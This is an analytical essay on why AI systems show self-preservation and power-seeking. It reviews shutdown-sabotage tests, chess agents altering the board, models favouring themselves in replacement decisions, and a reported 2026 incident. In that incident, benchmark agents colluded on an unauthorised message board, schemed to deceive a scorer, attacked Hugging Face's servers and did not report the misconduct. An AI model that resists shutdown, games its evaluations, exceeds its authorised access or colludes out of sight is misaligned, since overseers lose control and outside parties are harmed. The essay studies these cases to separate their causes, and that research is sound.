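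There is now much more behaviour to explain. In tests, language models have sabotaged their own shutdown and argued against their own replacement. In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes the self-preserving behaviour that researchers have seen in tests to instrumental convergence, not to a survival instinct. But the same behaviour could have at least three other causes, and a different change should make it stop in each case:

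| Possible cause | Why a system might resist shutdown | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | It works out that it can't achieve its goal if it is off. | Making survival useless for the goal, for example by shutting it down only after the task is finished |
| A habit from training | Similar behaviour earned it rewards before. | Using a version of the model from before that training |
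| Imitation of text | It continues a familiar story about a rogue machine. | Removing the cues that suggest the story, but keeping the incentives |
| The wording of the task | It takes its instructions to mean that finishing comes first. | Saying plainly which instruction has priority |

These causes can work together. For example, training might reward a system for reasoning about means and ends, which would give it both the habit and the reasoning.

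### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known tests of shutdown resistance come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. According to BlueDot, which ran a short project to replicate them, Palisade reported in September 2025 that several leading language models sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which researchers gave models a series of maths problems to solve and partway through told them to shut down. The models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to.

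Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives a less dramatic explanation for the shutdown resistance in Palisade's test. The company's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during the test and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it saw as its main goal. When the team stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

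This is good evidence that wording mattered, but it doesn't show that the original instructions were unclear. One participant in the online discussion compared them to telling someone to take a maths quiz, and to let go of their pen if anybody comes to take it. Hardly anyone would hide the pen. Another participant suggested that the model could infer that avoiding shutdown was useful, but that this wasn't enough to make it disobey an explicit order. On that reading, the instrumental reasoning was present under both prompts, and the clearer one added a constraint.

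A third participant distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model tries to stay on because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its current task. In the general kind, training has made the model seek its own survival whatever it is doing. The results fit the narrow kind and don't rule out the general one. The two research teams may mostly agree on this, because someone from the Palisade team later wrote that they and one of the DeepMind researchers agreed that the resistance came largely from a drive to complete tasks, not from a general drive to survive.

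If so, the models behaved somewhat like Russell's coffee robot, which also protects itself only to complete its errand. That would support the pursuit claim, but only for one kind of task and only until somebody gives a clear order. To check this, researchers could schedule the shutdown for after the last maths problem and see whether the models still interfered. Another suggestion from the discussion was to give a model a goal through training, so that the test doesn't depend on two conflicting instructions.

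*Lessons from a Chimp* also describes agents that played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. They occasionally cheated by altering the board, especially when the researchers told them that they couldn't win by normal play. These agents resemble Omohundro's robot more than an ordinary chess program does, because they could act outside the game. The warning made cheating more useful, as the instrumental explanation requires, but the agents may also have taken it as a hint to cheat. Researchers could remove the hint but keep the incentive by letting the agents discover for themselves that they were losing.

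### Models that argue for their own side

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested models for inconsistent decisions instead of asking them whether they wanted to survive. Each model had to decide whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. It faced every decision twice with identical performance figures, first as one of the two systems and then as the other. A model showed self-preservation bias if it kept the old system when it was in that role but chose the replacement when the roles were switched.

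Migliarini and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios, with each model playing both the system in use and its proposed replacement. The new system was up to 5 percentage points better on average. Thirteen of the models voted for themselves in both roles in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. As the system in use, they often invented switching costs, which they dismissed when they were the replacement. A model that tossed a coin each time would vote for itself in both roles in 25 per cent of scenarios, but it would vote against itself in both roles just as often, which was extremely rare among the models tested.

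The inconsistency is real, but it might reflect role-playing rather than self-preservation. Each prompt gave the model a role with an interest in the outcome, and a lawyer who argues for a landlord one day and a tenant the next isn't trying to survive. Instrumental reasoning wouldn't clearly recommend the bias either. Installing a better system serves the goal of getting some work done well, unless the replacement would pursue a different goal. The bias shrank when the prompt presented the replacement as a continuation of the same model. A system that cared about its goal might respond this way, but so might one playing a role whose interests were no longer threatened.

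The effect of reasoning is also awkward for the instrumental explanation. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and more of it generally reduced the bias:

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 41.6% |

If these models kept themselves in use because they had worked out that survival would help them, more reasoning should have made them more likely to reach that conclusion. More reasoning may also have made them more likely to notice that they were being unfair or being tested. A better comparison would be to have each model argue for one of two accounting packages. If it were just as inconsistent about those, the bias would have nothing to do with its own survival.

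The bias also did not consistently increase with capability. Grok-4-fast and the much weaker Mistral-Nemo both showed it about 77 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did nearly as well as Grok on a test of difficult science questions, showed it only 3.5 per cent of the time. Migliarini and colleagues attribute this to its safety training. All the models faced the same situations, so these differences fit Turner's view that convergence depends on how a system makes decisions.

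Models may also protect each other. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggest that models may have learned this from human writing, in which people protect loved ones and even strangers. They also mention a general aversion to harming other agents as a possible explanation. Keeping another model running doesn't usually help a model with its own task, so instrumental reasoning about that task can't explain it. If models protect others as readily as themselves, some apparent self-preservation might have the same non-instrumental cause. Researchers could test this by varying whether the other model's survival helps with the task.

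### Following one model through training

Most tests cover only finished models, so they can't show which stage of training produced a behaviour. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested sixteen versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points after its initial training. The model first learned from example answers, then learned to prefer some answers over others, and finally was trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding. The researchers expected any convergent behaviour to appear in this last stage, because it directly rewards success.

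Every version answered the same 76 questions from a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. The questions cover six topics, including shutdown, self-copying, hacking and deception. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning the thesis predicts:

| Point in training | Answers with such reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
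| After learning preferences | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate nearly doubled, then fell to less than half its starting level. Compared with the first version, the final model dropped such reasoning on 13 questions and added it on three. In a preliminary test of a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent between the first and final versions. Alparslan and colleagues also found that harmful-sounding questions didn't explain the pattern.

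This is evidence against the simple rule that more reinforcement learning produces more power-seeking. But money, allies and survival were of little use to the model in its training problems, so the problems were a weak test of what happens when these help a system earn rewards. An agent that learns by running a business might develop differently.

The measurements are also rough. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o about 69 per cent of the time on average, but only 55 per cent at the peak, which is little better than random guessing. The researchers limited each response to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word). If later versions wrote longer reasoning, this limit might have cut off some answers before the relevant reasoning appeared. Alparslan and colleagues warn that the absolute rates aren't reliable, and that an answer containing such reasoning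 doesn't establish that the model has a matching goal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident avoids one weakness of these tests, because nobody designed it to provoke power-seeking. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data that would prove it had broken in. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible.

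*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what happened for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. About 1,200 of them, most of which had been given impossible tasks, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

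Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they organised large projects to learn about the scorer and deceive it. These projects led to the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July. About 700 agents took part, hoping to find records of earlier attempts and clues to how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so the answers they already had would have been enough.

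The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 of these transcripts. The investigators asked AI systems to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
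| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that an agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI systems labelled about 60 agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to check these labels carefully. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They found that it sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

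### Passing a test or gaining power?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, stresses a different side of the behaviour in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ajeya Cotra*). She says the agents did many things for broad reasons of the kind instrumental convergence predicts, often without a specific account of how these actions would help them cheat. For example, they worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group. She sees a general interest in increasing their capabilities, knowledge and "freedom of action".

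Her reading is compatible with the finding about the scorer. A student who wants only to pass an exam might steal a master key to the school because it could help, and the key would be useful for many other goals too. Similarly, the agents were trying to pass a test, and many of them sought access and credentials that would help with almost anything. Their behavior is probably the clearest support so far for the pursuit claim. The attack also shows that a system can do serious harm without a grand ambition.

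But all these agents had similar tasks, whereas the thesis is about agents with different goals. Having so many agents also does little to answer the sampling objection. They were copies of two models and influenced each other, so their behaviour is closer to one example of a crowd than to hundreds of independent decisions. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined, often soon after others had reported progress.

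Habits from training could also explain much of the behaviour. Redwood Research notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Cotra says OpenAI's report indicates that training rewarded some attacks on infrastructure, and perhaps the use of message boards. An agent might therefore collect credentials because doing so had been rewarded before, without considering whether they were generally useful. Cotra replies that training can't have rewarded the whole plan, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training and the projects took days. She thinks they combined learned habits with a general ability to plan, as people do.

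Imitation probably explains the style of the messages better than their content. Cotra says that human writing gave the models the concepts of sacrifice and of a collective, which they used constantly. A model only imitating hacker stories would be less likely to spend days on the details of a scoring program.

Unclear instructions explain even less of the agents' behaviour. The agents knew which flaw they were supposed to use and discussed the restriction at length. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face. But messages from other agents may have worked like new instructions, especially since a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases.

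A commenter on Cotra's post about the incident, which first appeared on the blog Planned Obsolescence, proposed the simpler explanation that perhaps the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do that. This explanation still describes instrumental reasoning. It does remove the suggestion that the agents valued power for its own sake, but the thesis never required them to.

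Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their run, so that others could learn from the result. Many of the volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway, because they had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have. One agent that still had a large budget decided its prospects were close to zero and called the sacrifice "rational". Another dropped a planned experiment minutes before submitting its work, because it judged the risk to its own task outweighed what the others would learn.

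That is roughly how agents should behave if they value survival only as a means. Some gave up their place in the run when keeping it no longer served their task, which an agent with a survival instinct would be less willing to do. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help the others, so these agents seem to have cared about the group's success too, perhaps because they had been trained to collaborate.

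None of this establishes the catastrophic claim. The agents gained control over resources that mattered to people, but they used it to look for a way to pass a test. The investigators found little reasoning by the agents about how to avoid human detection, but they didn't investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

Several comparisons would help separate the explanations. Researchers could tell some agents exactly how the scorer works and see whether they still try to break into other systems. They could also offer agents credentials that plainly can't help with the task. An agent that was reasoning about its task should ignore them, while one with a habit of collecting access might take them. To find out where the habit came from, researchers could test versions of the model saved before the message boards appeared in training.

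Outsiders can't do this at present. OpenAI says it deactivated the internal model after the incident and restricted access to it, and the investigators were never able to query it. Their remit also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and study their training data. METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by major developers' agents, such as escaping from a test environment, falsifying results or going against what users wanted. These cases show that the July attack wasn't unique, but nobody can calculate a rate of misbehaviour without knowing how many runs went normally.

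### When systems hold back

Evidence that AI systems show restraint needs the same scrutiny. To support his view that language models understand what people want, Thorstad presented a conversation in which GPT-4o refused to give everybody tumours to cure cancer. In a second exchange, he asked whether it would collect keys and leave the chests locked, as one simple agent had learned to do. GPT-4o, which he described as "appropriately horrified", said no, because the game gave points for opening chests.

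These replies show that the model could recognise a bad strategy when somebody described it. But the wording of a question like "would you consider infecting all living humans?" makes the right answer obvious, and the model had no task to complete and nothing to gain. A refusal in conversation could come from good values, but also from imitating human writing, from being trained to refuse harmful requests, or from the question itself. GPT-4o is also an old model now. A better test would give a current model tools and a hard task for which a harmful method works best, without mentioning that method.

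The July incident came close to being such a test. The agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but they rarely stopped. One reasoned that the attack was outside its intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Three to six agents considered telling a human about the misconduct they saw, but none did. This undermines the inference from what a system says about an action to what it will do, though it doesn't show that GPT-4o would have acted against its own stated reasons.

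A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. Another continued but refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risks. A third asked on the message board for permission to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access).

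It is unclear why agents that were willing to attack a company would object to a polite email. They may have learned specific rules against deceiving people and destroying data, without a more general concern for those they might harm. Or they may have judged the email a poor way to get what they wanted and given the ethical reason because it sounded right. Researchers could test this by increasing the forbidden act's usefulness and its harm one at a time. Each change should affect the behavior of agents that weigh harm against usefulness, but have little effect on agents that follow a fixed rule.
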